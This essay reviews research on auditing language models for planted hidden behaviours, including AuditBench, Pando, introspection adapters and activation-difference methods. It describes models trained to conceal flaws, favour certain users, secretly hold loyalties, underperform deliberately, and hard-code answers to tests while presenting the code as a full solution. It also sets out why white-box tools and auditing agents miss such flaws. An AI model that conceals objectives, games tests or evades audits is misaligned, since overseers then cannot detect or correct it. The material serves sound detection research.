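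Nothing worked well on the hardest group. Nine of the 12 tools scored below the default agent, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. As with the hard flaw in the worked example, success on a flaw this hard would count for a lot, but the tools produced hardly any more successes than the agent achieved by chatting.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which training configuration best resembles future frontier models. They warn that a benchmark with a single configuration could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

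An auditor who gave the four groups equal weight would expect the average white-box tool to add roughly nothing, while one who looked only at the easiest group would expect a gain of nearly seven points. The average slightly understates the better tools, because steering towards honesty reached only 22.3% overall. The other four white-box tools must average about three points above the default agent. That gain is modest, and an auditor would still need to know whether the tools help on the model at hand.

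### Comparing tools on the same models

Another reason to value planted flaws is that audits of them can be repeated. Human investigators can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. An AI agent can start afresh with a different tool, and other researchers can give the same agent a tool that didn't exist when the benchmark came out. Audits of natural flaws tend to involve a different model each time and an uncertain answer, which makes it hard to compare tools.

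However, a comparison on one behaviour could easily mislead. The default agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information that might help a user harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. The agent that could also read Petri's results identified it in 37. On models that defer to users who are wrong, the agent with Petri succeeded 41 times and the default agent 17. A researcher who had tested only one of these behaviours would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about Petri.

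In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test their own tool. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it learned in training. The researchers planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one adapter to work on all of those models. The standard *AuditBench* agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool.

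The adapter also succeeded outside *AuditBench*. On the rebuilt reward-model sycophant, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two for the unmodified model, but it never stated their common cause, which was the actual hidden objective. Shenoy and colleagues also trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in cipher. With another model summarising its reports, the adapter revealed the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts. Neither kind of model resembled those used to train the adapter, so these results should count as some evidence in its favour.

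This evidence would be stronger if the adapter less often reported flaws that a model doesn't have. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of its responses reported this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its responses on *AuditBench* models, which don't have it. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate, particularly on the original model before fine-tuning, where the adapter often reports behaviours from its own training set.

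The benchmark can also show how much a tool's success depends on how researchers build it. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version, with a different steering procedure and new contrasting examples for finding the honesty direction. This version raised the agent's success rate on the document-trained models to between 83% and 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering. This very large improvement would have been hard to establish without a fixed set of targets, though it covers only the half of the benchmark on which other tools also did well.

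Comparisons like these are valid only within one release of the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected an error in their training data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. Their best tool now scores 58.0%, compared with 53% in the release that Shenoy and colleagues used, so it is unknown whether the introspection adapter still leads.

Each tool's overall score comes from 896 runs, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours. The score is therefore a much less precise guide to how the tool would rank on a new behaviour than the number of runs suggests.

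### What the planted flaws still have in common

The data error shows how one artefact can affect a supposedly varied set of models. On average, 11.2% of the examples in the KTO training data had a user's message where the assistant's response should have been. As a result, KTO-trained models sometimes finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. A scan of the agent's transcripts found this in 20.3% of them, nearly all from KTO-trained models. These models covered all 14 behaviours and both planting methods, but they shared this artefact, which was unrelated to either.

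Correcting the error removed that artefact, but others could remain. All 56 models are narrow fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers added each flaw after the rest of the model's training. An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that this timing matters. When they applied an introspection adapter to a model that had acquired an *AuditBench* behaviour after the adapter's training, it reported the behaviour 22% to 26% of the time. When they trained an adapter on models that already contained the behaviour, the rate fell to between 8% and 10%. That is still above the 0% without an adapter, but it suggests that the tool works partly by detecting what is new, and a natural flaw might have been in the model for most of its training.

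The behaviours may also be less varied in practice than intended. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen 3 14B models that accompany *AuditBench*. They decided in advance that a model would pass if it showed its behaviour on more than half the relevant prompts and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed, and those that failed included the models for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to Russia.

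The main set may not have the same problem, since by Sheshadri and colleagues' measure every Llama model shows its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model does. But if a model barely shows its planted behaviour, testing a tool on it provides little evidence about the tool, and a benchmark with 14 named behaviours may effectively contain fewer.

It also makes the groups harder to compare. If the demonstration-trained models had lower expression rates, for instance, tools might do worse on them because there was less behaviour to find. *AuditBench* does not match expression rates across its groups, so it can't rule this out.

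In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training to match the resulting models, so that all showed the behaviour about equally often, with most rates within six percentage points of a reference model's. They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement of it on these models.

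The tools' scores still varied widely with the training method. The ranking of methods by difficulty also changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model, so researchers can't simply find the hardest method and use that. Scores also changed when the method and behaviour stayed the same but the training data was generated differently. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain these results, because shuffling the order of the data had little effect, though the researchers checked this only for the cake-baking behaviour.

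These findings are a reason not to read much into a tool's success on flaws planted in one way, but they strengthen the case for varying the method. Planting methods differ so much in how readable they leave a model that a tool that succeeded on all of them would have passed something close to several separate tests. If every method left models equally readable, testing a tool on seven models would be little better than testing it on one.

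Side effects of planting may account for some of the differences. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A low score can therefore reflect damage to the model as well as a well-hidden flaw. This is only a correlation, and it isn't consistent. Among models that Wang and colleagues trained to show gender bias in medical questions, a similar tool detected less of the bias in those with better chat quality. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues checked three retrained models and found that they kept 95.4% of the original model's instruction-following performance on average, which is somewhat reassuring.

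Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a range of behaviours but also use many construction methods, and that researchers not treat any single model's result as meaningful by itself. They also tested a construction method that *AuditBench* lacks. They had models with planted behaviours generate conversations, then trained fresh models of the other type on them. The new models showed the behaviours at similar rates, but the activation oracles' average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. A tool that does well on both of *AuditBench*'s planting methods could therefore still do badly on a third.

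## The case that failure is weaker evidence than it looks

The argument that failure is stronger evidence than success depends on the easier-target assumption. In the worked example, missing the easy flaw lowered the auditor's confidence from 30% to 7% only because a capable tool had a 95% chance of finding it. But even a capable tool will fail the test if the person using it misinterprets its output, or if the model contains nothing the tool could have read.

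If that chance is really 75%, a miss lowers the auditor's confidence only to 26%. Three independent problems, each with a 7% or 8% chance of making a capable tool fail, would be enough to lower the chance from 95% to about 75%.

This calculation leaves the auditor slightly too confident in the tool, because whatever spoils the test for a capable tool may also spoil it for an incapable one. If both success rates fell by the same proportion, the incapable tool would find the flaw 55% of the time instead of 70%, and a miss would lower the auditor's confidence to 19%. Which figure is closer depends on how incapable tools pass. If they pass because the agent can discover flattery just by chatting, the earlier figure is closer, since the agent will discover it however badly it uses the tool. Either way, the drop in confidence is much smaller than the original drop.

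### Good evidence in the wrong hands

Besides giving each tool to an agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools in *AuditBench* without one. In one test, they put all of a tool's output into a single prompt and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the agent, for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, they told a larger Claude model what the behaviour was and asked whether each piece of output would lead an auditor to it. Vague hints didn't count, and neither did signals that an auditor would miss when scanning a lot of output. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

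Agents often don't use the tools they have, or use them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the target to continue raw text, the agent never did. The scaffolded version of this tool reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found the same behaviours in only about 15% of runs. The technique and the models were the same, so the failure came from how the agents used the tool. Agents that could write the start of the target's reply often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

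Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they had an agent investigate models trained to show demographic biases in medical questions. The agent had 15 turns and was encouraged to use most of them, but when it could only chat, it used 3.4 on average.

A tool can also distract an agent from a better line of inquiry. In *AuditBench*, agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misalignment they didn't have. On the easiest group of models, the agent scored 5 and 11 percentage points below the default with these two tools.

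One of the medical audits shows how this happens. The model had learned to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. Without steering, the agent noticed the preference for aggressive treatment and scored 3.11 out of 5 on average. With steering, it scored the minimum of 1 in every run. In one sample case, the patient had started taking valproic acid, and the steered model's reply mentioned lithium, which was not in the case. The agent decided that the model habitually linked bipolar disorder with lithium, and used one run's whole budget on the idea. It never tested whether the patient's age mattered.

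The tool was partly responsible for this. It produced the false lead about lithium, and it could produce similar ones when an auditor is looking for a natural flaw. A failure is weaker evidence against a tool if the investigator didn't use the tool than if the tool misled the investigator.

The agent can also have good evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion from it. One *AuditBench* model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only returns the answers expected by the tests, and presents this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found features with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". These labels are close to the behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not test for hard-coded answers. Recognising evidence for a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the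 hypothesis. The same problem occurs with black-box tools. Petri's summaries plainly described another model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and agents mistook it for sycophancy.

How far this excuses a tool depends on what the tool is supposed to do. A tool that is supposed to help auditors has failed if no auditor can use its output, but the agent's failure is much weaker evidence against the claim that a tool extracts information about a model's goals. The *AuditBench* agent was also a small model limited to 25,000 tokens, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

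The choice of agent can greatly affect an audit's results. Before running their audits, Wang and colleagues compared candidate agents on three biased models. GPT-5's scores on the three differed by up to 1.67 points, whereas Llama 3.3 70B scored the same on all of them. A researcher who relied on Llama would have concluded that the three models were equally hard to audit.

### Failures on Pando

In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues gave the investigator fewer ways to make a mistake. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden decision trees. In one scenario, the model receives a car's brand, price, year and other fields, and outputs yes or no on whether to buy it. The simplest trees test one field. For example, one model recommends a car only if it dates from 2010 or earlier. The most complex trees test up to four of the ten fields in turn.

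The researchers trained some models to give the true reason for each decision, some to give a false reason, and some to give none. They did this because of what they call the elicitation confounder, the possibility that if a model explains its decisions when asked, an investigator with a white-box tool may succeed just by asking, and the tool will get the credit.

A language model, the investigator, then receives ten of the target's decisions and a tool's output on those ten cases, and writes down its guess at the rule. Another language model applies that guess to 90 new cases, and its accuracy is the tool's score. All the tools work from the same ten cases and the investigator always receives the output, so a failure can't be due to an agent never opening its tool.

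When the models' stated reasons were true, prompting the models did at least as well as every white-box tool. When the reasons were false or missing, which is where white-box tools should have had the advantage, most did no better than a baseline given only the ten decisions. The exceptions were gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly each field influences the choice between yes and no.

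The researchers think the other tools failed because they mostly show what a model represents, which isn't necessarily what it uses. A car's brand may show up clearly in the activations whether or not the model bases its decision on it. Whether a field affected the decision explained about 56% of the variation in one gradient method's output, but less than 2.5% for the tools that don't use gradients.

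This looks like a serious failure. The rules were simple, the researchers knew them exactly, and the models didn't explain their own behavior, which is the situation people build such tools for. One of the benchmark's developers trusts the negative results more than the positive ones, partly because each field corresponds to a few words in the prompt, which makes the task easier for gradient methods than a real audit would be. The argument from failure again implies that a tool that can't beat a baseline here probably isn't ready for anything harder.

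One reason for caution is that the investigator still adds a lot of noise. When Wang and colleagues ran the same gradient method five times on one of the models, the resulting rules ranged from 47% to 87% accuracy. The other reason is the condition of the models.

### Damage from planting

Wang and colleagues compared 80 of the *Pando* car-buying models, all from the group that gives no reasons, with the base model before any rule was planted in it. To measure chat quality, a judge model graded answers to general questions, and the *Pando* models kept 85.7% of the base model's score. The share fell as the rules became more complicated, from 89.6% for the simplest trees to 79.6% for the deepest.

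They also measured how natural the models' reasoning was. A judge read worked solutions to school maths problems and tried to tell which came from the altered model and which from the base model. If the judge is right with probability $d$, the score is

$$2(1-d),$$

so a model that the judge can't tell from the original scores 100%. The *Pando* models scored 46.7%, which means that the judge was right about 77% of the time. In one example, a model that had learned to give one-word answers produced no explanation at all when asked for one. An investigator would find such a model hard to question for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it hides a rule.

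Planting the rules needn't have done this much damage. Wang and colleagues returned to the same base model and planted the same 80 rules with DPO, requiring each new model to follow its rule at least 95% of the time. On average, the new models kept about 94% of the base model's chat quality and 88% of its reasoning naturalness. They also kept more of its general knowledge than the earlier models did.

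To see whether interpretability tools did better on the healthier models, Wang and colleagues ran nine methods, including two baselines, on both versions of each model. They then compared the change in each method's accuracy with the changes in the model's health. The link was clear for the logit lens. Changes in the four health measures explained 25% of the variation in its change in accuracy, beyond what the depth of the tree explained. Its accuracy tended to improve most on models whose chat quality and general knowledge had improved most. One other tool, which traces chains of features through the network, showed a link, but leaving out a single model could make it statistically insignificant. The other seven methods showed no reliable link.

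This doesn't show that the logit lens did better on average after the retraining. Wang and colleagues don't report before-and-after averages in the main text or the appendices. They would have found the same link if the lens had improved on the models that recovered most and got worse on those that recovered least, with no gain overall.

The logit lens did help more after retraining on one model, whose rule depended mainly on the car's brand. On the original version, the investigator proposed a rule about price alone in four of five runs, and was 56% accurate with it. On the retrained version, the word "BMW" rose in the logit lens's rankings when the model rejected a BMW, from an average position of about 23rd to 8th. The investigator now named both brand and price in four of five runs, with accuracy between 74% and 77%. This suggests how damage could hide a rule from the logit lens, but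 one chosen case can't show how often that happens.

This kind of correlation is also not necessarily causal. Among the 80 original models, almost every method did better on the healthier ones, but so did the baseline that saw only ten of the model's decisions. Those decisions followed the rule whether or not the model was healthy, so the model's health couldn't have helped the baseline. Wang and colleagues found that the complexity of the rules was responsible. Some trees that look deep depend on a single field, and a simple rule is both easier to guess and less damaging to plant. Once they controlled for complexity, the correlations disappeared.

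Comparing each model with its own retrained version removes most of this problem, because the rule stays the same. It may not remove all of it, because a complex rule could do more damage the first time and so leave more room for both health and accuracy to improve. Wang and colleagues call the relationship correlational.

The same goes for the correlation of 0.76 between general knowledge and the logit lens's performance on 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The correlation falls to 0.16 when the lens is applied to the difference from the base model's activations instead of the model's own, and it is slightly negative for activation oracles. The 0.76 also mostly reflects how the models were trained. Those trained with DPO kept more knowledge than those trained by imitation, and the logit lens worked better on them. Perhaps it worked better because training had damaged them less,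 but DPO could equally have caused both the retained knowledge and the better performance.

Flaws are not always easier to see in healthier models. In the medical models, a racial bias was easier to read when medical accuracy was better, but a gender bias was harder to read. So when a tool fails on a damaged model, we can't assume that it would have succeeded on a healthy one, and we don't know how much of the failure is due to the tool.

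There are other cases besides *Pando*. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal note based on a few weeks of exploratory work, argues that researchers need model organisms that are much more natural. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that many published model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than their base models.

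### Flaws with nothing for the tool to read

An otherwise healthy model can misbehave reliably and still contain nothing that a particular tool could detect. Each tool relies on assumptions about how a model stores information. A sparse autoencoder works only if the behaviour involves features in its dictionary, which researchers usually build from the model before planting the flaw. The logit lens works only if the behaviour is associated with particular words, and a tool for exposing hidden objectives works only if the model has one.

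Anthropic had some evidence that its reward-model sycophant had a hidden goal, because the model exploited errors it had never been trained to exploit. But a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations of a single habit may have learned only the habit. If so, the test counts a tool as wrong when it correctly reports no hidden goal.

The information may also be absent when the tool is applied. One of the *AuditBench* models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. The agent did very well when the target wrote the user's messages and a second model supplied varied contexts. On the models with weaker concealment training, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs after document training and 14 of 16 after training on demonstrations. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the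 behaviour.

The behaviour was therefore present in the model, but the autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. If a model favours Anthropic researchers only when it is talking to one, those activations may have contained no sign of the favouritism. Integrated gradients had the same problem with Denain and Steinhardt's trojans when none of the photographs contained the trigger.

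An auditor looking for a natural flaw won't know which prompts bring it out either, so the failure is still evidence against running these tools on generic prompts, though it is much weaker evidence against reading activations in general.

The *Pando* results can be read similarly. The training may have adjusted how the model weighs a car's brand and price without giving it any internal description of the rule. Gradient methods can detect this because they measure influence on the answer, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders would need the rule to appear as something like a concept. Those two tools might still detect a goal that a model represents explicitly, but nobody knows whether natural hidden objectives take that form.

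### One weak tool or a weak class of tools

Even when a test is fair, a failure shows only that one version of a tool failed. After *AuditBench* was released, two commenters in an online discussion disagreed about how far to generalize from such a failure.

The first commenter was surprised by the effect of concealment training. This training targets what a model says, so one would expect it to hurt black-box tools more than white-box ones. The commenter had thought that comparing the tools on such models might even be unfair to the black-box ones. Yet the white-box tools mostly failed to do better. The commenter took this as meaningful evidence against the whole approach of auditing with tools that try to read high-level facts from activations without first working out the model's detailed mechanisms. The commenter still thought the approach was fairly likely to help detect a model with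 coherent misaligned goals, but knew of no strong evidence for that.

The second commenter agreed that the result was bad news, but distinguished the best current methods from all those that people might invent. Researchers have explored only a little of the very broad class of white-box methods. On this view, the result counts mainly against the existing tools and against the idea that the field has made much progress. The commenter accepted that it also counts somewhat against looking for new tools of the same kind, because people have already put a decent amount of work into finding them.

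The corrected *AuditBench* results give the first commenter reason to be surprised. On document-trained models, stronger concealment training eliminated the white-box tools' average gain but barely affected the best black-box tool. Still, the second commenter is right that evidence against a tool is weaker evidence against its class. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that some white-box method can be made useful for auditing, and that if so, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of producing one. A single failure lowers the 50% only to 44%, but five independent failures lower it to 25%.

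*AuditBench* tested five white-box tools, but their failures were far from independent and should count as fewer than five. All five tools relied on the same investigator and base model, and three read activations from the same generic prompts.

A bad version of a method can make the method look worse than it is. The original honesty steering hurt the agent on document-trained models, but the redesigned version helped it a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more work on their tools would probably improve the results. They had to add several stages of filtering because raw output from the autoencoder and the activation oracle was too long and noisy for an agent to use.

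One can always say that a better version would have worked, but this defence becomes less convincing as people try harder to find one. *Pando* tried at least five ways of using sparse autoencoders, then ran an automated search for better methods, which found nothing that clearly beat the best gradient method. It didn't retrain the autoencoders on the altered models, so some room for improvement remains. But a failure after that much effort is stronger evidence against this class of tool than the failure of a single default configuration.

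### Checks before blaming the tool

Researchers can address most of these objections by checking for these problems. They would need to establish that the model shows the flaw and otherwise works normally, that some other method can find the flaw, and that the investigator can use the tool's output. If all of this holds, a capable tool should again be very likely to find an easy flaw, and missing it should count heavily against the tool.

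Checking the flaw itself means measuring how often the model shows it, both on prompts that should trigger it and on similar prompts that shouldn't. Wang and colleagues did this for their medical models. To count as having the gender bias, for example, a model had to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in at least 75% of the test cases about women and at most 5% of matching cases about men. Across three biases, only 163 of 603 trained models met the standard. Without the check, most of the tests would have been on models that didn't properly have the flaw.

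Checking a model's health means comparing it with the base model on knowledge, chat and reasoning. If it has deteriorated, researchers may be able to repair it by averaging its weights with the base model's:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{base}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

Wang and colleagues trained one model to favour aggressive treatment for young patients. Reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left this bias about as common. Lowering $q$ moved the model towards the base model and steadily restored its medical accuracy and natural reasoning, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too rare to count. Sheshadri and colleagues checked *AuditBench* less thoroughly. The three retrained models they examined still followed instructions well, but sometimes went off on tangents or invented facts, such as how many parameters PRISM-4 has.

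If no method can find a flaw, one tool's failure to find it is weak evidence about that tool in particular. This applies to the hardest group of *AuditBench* models, where no tool helped much beyond chatting with the model. A black-box success shows that the flaw is discoverable, but not that the activations contained any sign of it. For a white-box tool, the best comparison is another white-box tool working from the same prompts. Both the activation oracle and the sparse autoencoder helped the agent a great deal on the model that was trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation and given weaker concealment training. If the logit lens missed the behaviour in that model, it would be hard to argue that the activations contained no sign of it.

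Finally, researchers can test the tool separately from the investigator by showing its output to a judge who knows what the flaw is, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. If the judge sees strong evidence of the flaw but the investigator misses it, the failure lies with the investigator. If the judge sees none, the problem lies with the tool or the prompts it ran on. A judge who knows the answer may see evidence that isn't there, so researchers should also show the judge output from models without the flaw and count the false alarms.

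Even imperfect checks can make a miss more informative. If they raise a capable tool's chance of finding the easy flaw from 75% to 90%, while an incapable tool's chance stays at 70%, a miss lowers the auditor's confidence that the tool is capable from 30% to 12.5%, instead of to 26%. Failure after passing these checks is much stronger evidence against a tool, unless planted flaws are harder for it to find than natural ones.

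## Are planted flaws easier to find than flaws from ordinary training?

The main reason to think planted flaws are easier to find is that researchers usually plant them by training a model briefly on a single subject, whereas natural flaws come from training on an enormous mixture of data. The brief training often leaves a trace that simple tools can detect. But the trace depends a lot on how researchers plant the flaw, and not every tool can use it.

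### How narrow training could leave a trace

Suppose researchers train a finished model on 40,000 documents that all make false claims about baking cakes. The model will predict these documents better if it always gives cake-related words a higher probability, so training can shift its activations in a fixed "cake" direction whatever the input. In ordinary training, this shift would worsen predictions on documents about other subjects, such as tax law, so training would correct it. Narrow fine-tuning includes no such documents, so the shift remains when the model later processes unrelated text.

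Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, call this salience. Slocum had been planting false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents, and hoped to use the models to test auditing procedures. The models brought up the false facts in only loosely related situations, which made the audits too easy. Two other researchers then applied the logit lens and found signs of the false facts in the activations before anyone had asked about the subject. Models trained on a mixture of the documents and generic text still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less salient. Cloud and Slocum list Anthropic's auditing game among the experiments whose results might not generalise for this reason.

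Cloud and Slocum also describe two other effects of narrow fine-tuning that don't obviously make planted flaws easier to find. The training data leaves most of the model's behaviour unspecified, so odd side effects such as emergent misalignment can appear, and an investigator could waste time on them. They also suspect that narrowly trained behaviour is fragile, meaning it generalises less well and is more likely to disappear when the context changes. In a reply to the post, a researcher who had worked on models that hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password reported some evidence of this from a toy comparison. A fragile flaw could be harder to find than a natural one, because an investigator who asks about it in slightly the wrong way will see nothing.

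### Reading the trace from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the shift directly. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after planting, and looked at the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each. At each position $j$, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the planted model's, and averaged over the samples:

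$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{planted}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular text and keeps whatever the planting added to all of them.

The researchers decoded the average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope. For Patchscope, they gave the model a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again, inserted a scaled copy of the difference at the end, and recorded what the model predicted next. If the difference encodes cakes, the model tends to continue the pattern with a word like "cake". Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the planted subject.

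Minder and colleagues also used the difference for steering, adding it to the activations while the model answered 20 ordinary requests. They used the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with a planted love of cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" in its answer. This model had been trained only on number sequences, which can pass on a preference without mentioning it (an effect called subliminal learning). The trace can therefore reveal what a model has learned even when a reader of the training data would see only numbers.

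To test how useful the decoded words and steered answers were, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what the model's extra training had been for. They tested the agent on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had planted false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six had been trained to hide a secret word, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

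| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that could ask no questions did far better than the one that could ask 50, so it clearly learned a lot from the differences. But an agent can earn a grade of 2 on a false-fact model just by identifying the general subject, such as cake baking, without naming any of the false claims. A tool that reveals the subject would be very helpful in an audit, but an agent that stopped there would usually not have found the flaw.

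### Whether broad training leaves the same trace

If the trace really comes from overfitting to a narrow dataset, removing it should make a model worse at predicting the planting data and better at predicting everything else. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the planted model's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part of the original model's:

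$$\tilde{h}=P\,h^{\text{original}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{planted}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}.$$

All three models the researchers tried got worse at predicting the planting documents. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama, got better at predicting ordinary text, as the hypothesis implies. The third, a Gemma, got slightly worse at it, but no more than when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions. They think planting had changed this model so much that any replacement would disrupt it.

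The researchers also looked for traces of broader training. Ordinary chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no readable trace. Training that adapted models to a specialist domain left a weaker trace that was still partly readable. These results are the best evidence that natural flaws would lack the trace, but they are indirect. Chat training has no single subject, so there may have been no word for the tools to find. The results suggest that a natural flaw wouldn't dominate the average difference between two models, but they don't show that it would be hard to find by other means.

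In another experiment, the agent received differences measured against the model before chat training. These differences reflected all the chat training as well as the planted false facts, yet the agent's grades did not change significantly. The planted facts evidently stood out from the effects of a much larger body of training, an advantage that a flaw arising within that training would not have.

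A commenter on Cloud and Slocum's post objected that every technique for training language models is narrow, apart from pretraining on web text, and that frontier models show the same strange side effects. If so, natural flaws might leave readable traces too. The reply was that this is a matter of degree, because researchers' fine-tuning is even narrower. That seems right for the models trained on tens of thousands of documents about one subject. It is less convincing for a model that a developer trains for weeks on a single kind of programming task. Nobody has measured where the trace disappears between these extremes.

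### Documents and demonstrations

Most of the evidence for a strong trace comes from models trained on documents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a way to look for concentrated changes in the weights instead of the activations, which its researchers tried on *AuditBench*. Any difference between two weight matrices can be written as a sum of simple parts,

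$$W_{\text{planted}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

ordered from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the smallest. Each part changes the output in only one direction. The method keeps the largest part and discards the rest, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there and the incidental effects of training are not.

This worked substantially better than previous methods on models trained on documents, but it barely improved on the baseline for models trained on demonstrations. The two groups have the same 14 behaviours, so the choice of behaviour can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues mixed the demonstrations with an equal number of ordinary conversations, which would have penalised a constant shift. Another is that documents describe a behaviour in words, which may give the model a more concentrated representation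 of it than examples do. Whatever the reason, the claim that planted flaws leave an obvious trace is too broad, even within one benchmark.

### Planting a flaw during ordinary training

If planted flaws are easy to find because the planting is artificial, they should become harder to find as the planting becomes more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with their 61 cake, Italian-food and submarine models, made by seven training methods.

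The researchers matched expression rates only within each behaviour, measuring them on 435 relevant prompts. Models gave false cake advice about 30% of the time and favoured Italian food about 12% of the time, but mentioned submarines about 75% of the time. The researchers also excluded the submarine models trained on documents from their main results, because some of these revealed the behaviour in ordinary conversation.

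Six of the seven methods add a new stage to a finished model, using DPO, demonstrations or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, called integrated training, changes a stage the model would have gone through anyway. The developers of OLMo 2, one of the two original models, have published its training data, including 378,301 examples for the preference-training stage. Szablewski and colleagues altered or added examples amounting to less than 2.5% of this dataset and reran the whole stage. For the Italian-food preference, they rewrote the preferred answers to existing food questions. For the cake beliefs, they added pairs of answers that differed in a single false fact. The model therefore learned the behaviour alongside everything else in that stage, much as it might pick up a natural flaw from a small, unchecked part of the data.

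Activation oracles using differences between models identified the planted behaviour in integrated models 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the trained models, including the integrated ones. The integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to read with both oracles and steering, for essentially every behaviour and original model.

Logit lens results show how large the effect can be even when behaviour stays about the same. In the final layer of the OLMo submarine models, words related to the behaviour received 69% of the probability after training on unmixed demonstrations but 3% after integrated training, although the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often. Some of that gap is due to DPO itself, but a model given the same kind of preference training as a separate later stage scored 21%, so integration seems to matter too. The Italian-food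 models are an exception, because the logit lens detected the behaviour comparatively well in the integrated version.

The result supports the mechanism, since spreading a flaw through a broad dataset generally makes it harder to detect. It also means that some planted flaws are hard to find. If a tool misses a flaw that activation oracles find only a tenth of the time, the miss is very weak evidence against the tool.

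### Passing a flaw from one model to another

Integrated training takes a lot of compute and requires the original data. Szablewski and colleagues found that distillation, which takes less compute, also made flaws hard to read. They trained clean models on other models' answers to prompts about the relevant subject, always using teachers and students from different original models to rule out subliminal learning. This produced 96 students, including some taught by ordinary models that had only been instructed to show the behaviour.

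The activation oracles' accuracy fell to an average of 16.3% on the students of trained teachers, and it fell for every behaviour and both original models. Accuracy varied widely with the teacher's training, from 28.9% on students whose teachers had learned from demonstrations to 21.7% where the teachers had learned from documents and 5.6% where they had learned through DPO. The oracles were less accurate on students of teachers that had DPO as a separate stage (6.0%) than on the integrated models (10.8%).

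The researchers suggest that the original planting data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the teacher but not on a student that sees only the teacher's ordinary answers. They also did not filter the teachers' answers, so a student of an Italian-food model learned mostly from answers that didn't favour Italian food, which may be a simpler explanation.

A shared subject can't be the whole explanation for readable traces. The basic version of the student data was all about one subject (food, cakes or the military), yet students of DPO-trained teachers were still hard to read. Adding answers on unrelated subjects lowered the oracles' accuracy on these students by less than two points on average. This is evidence against the simplest version of the mechanism, in which any dataset with a constant theme produces a readable shift.

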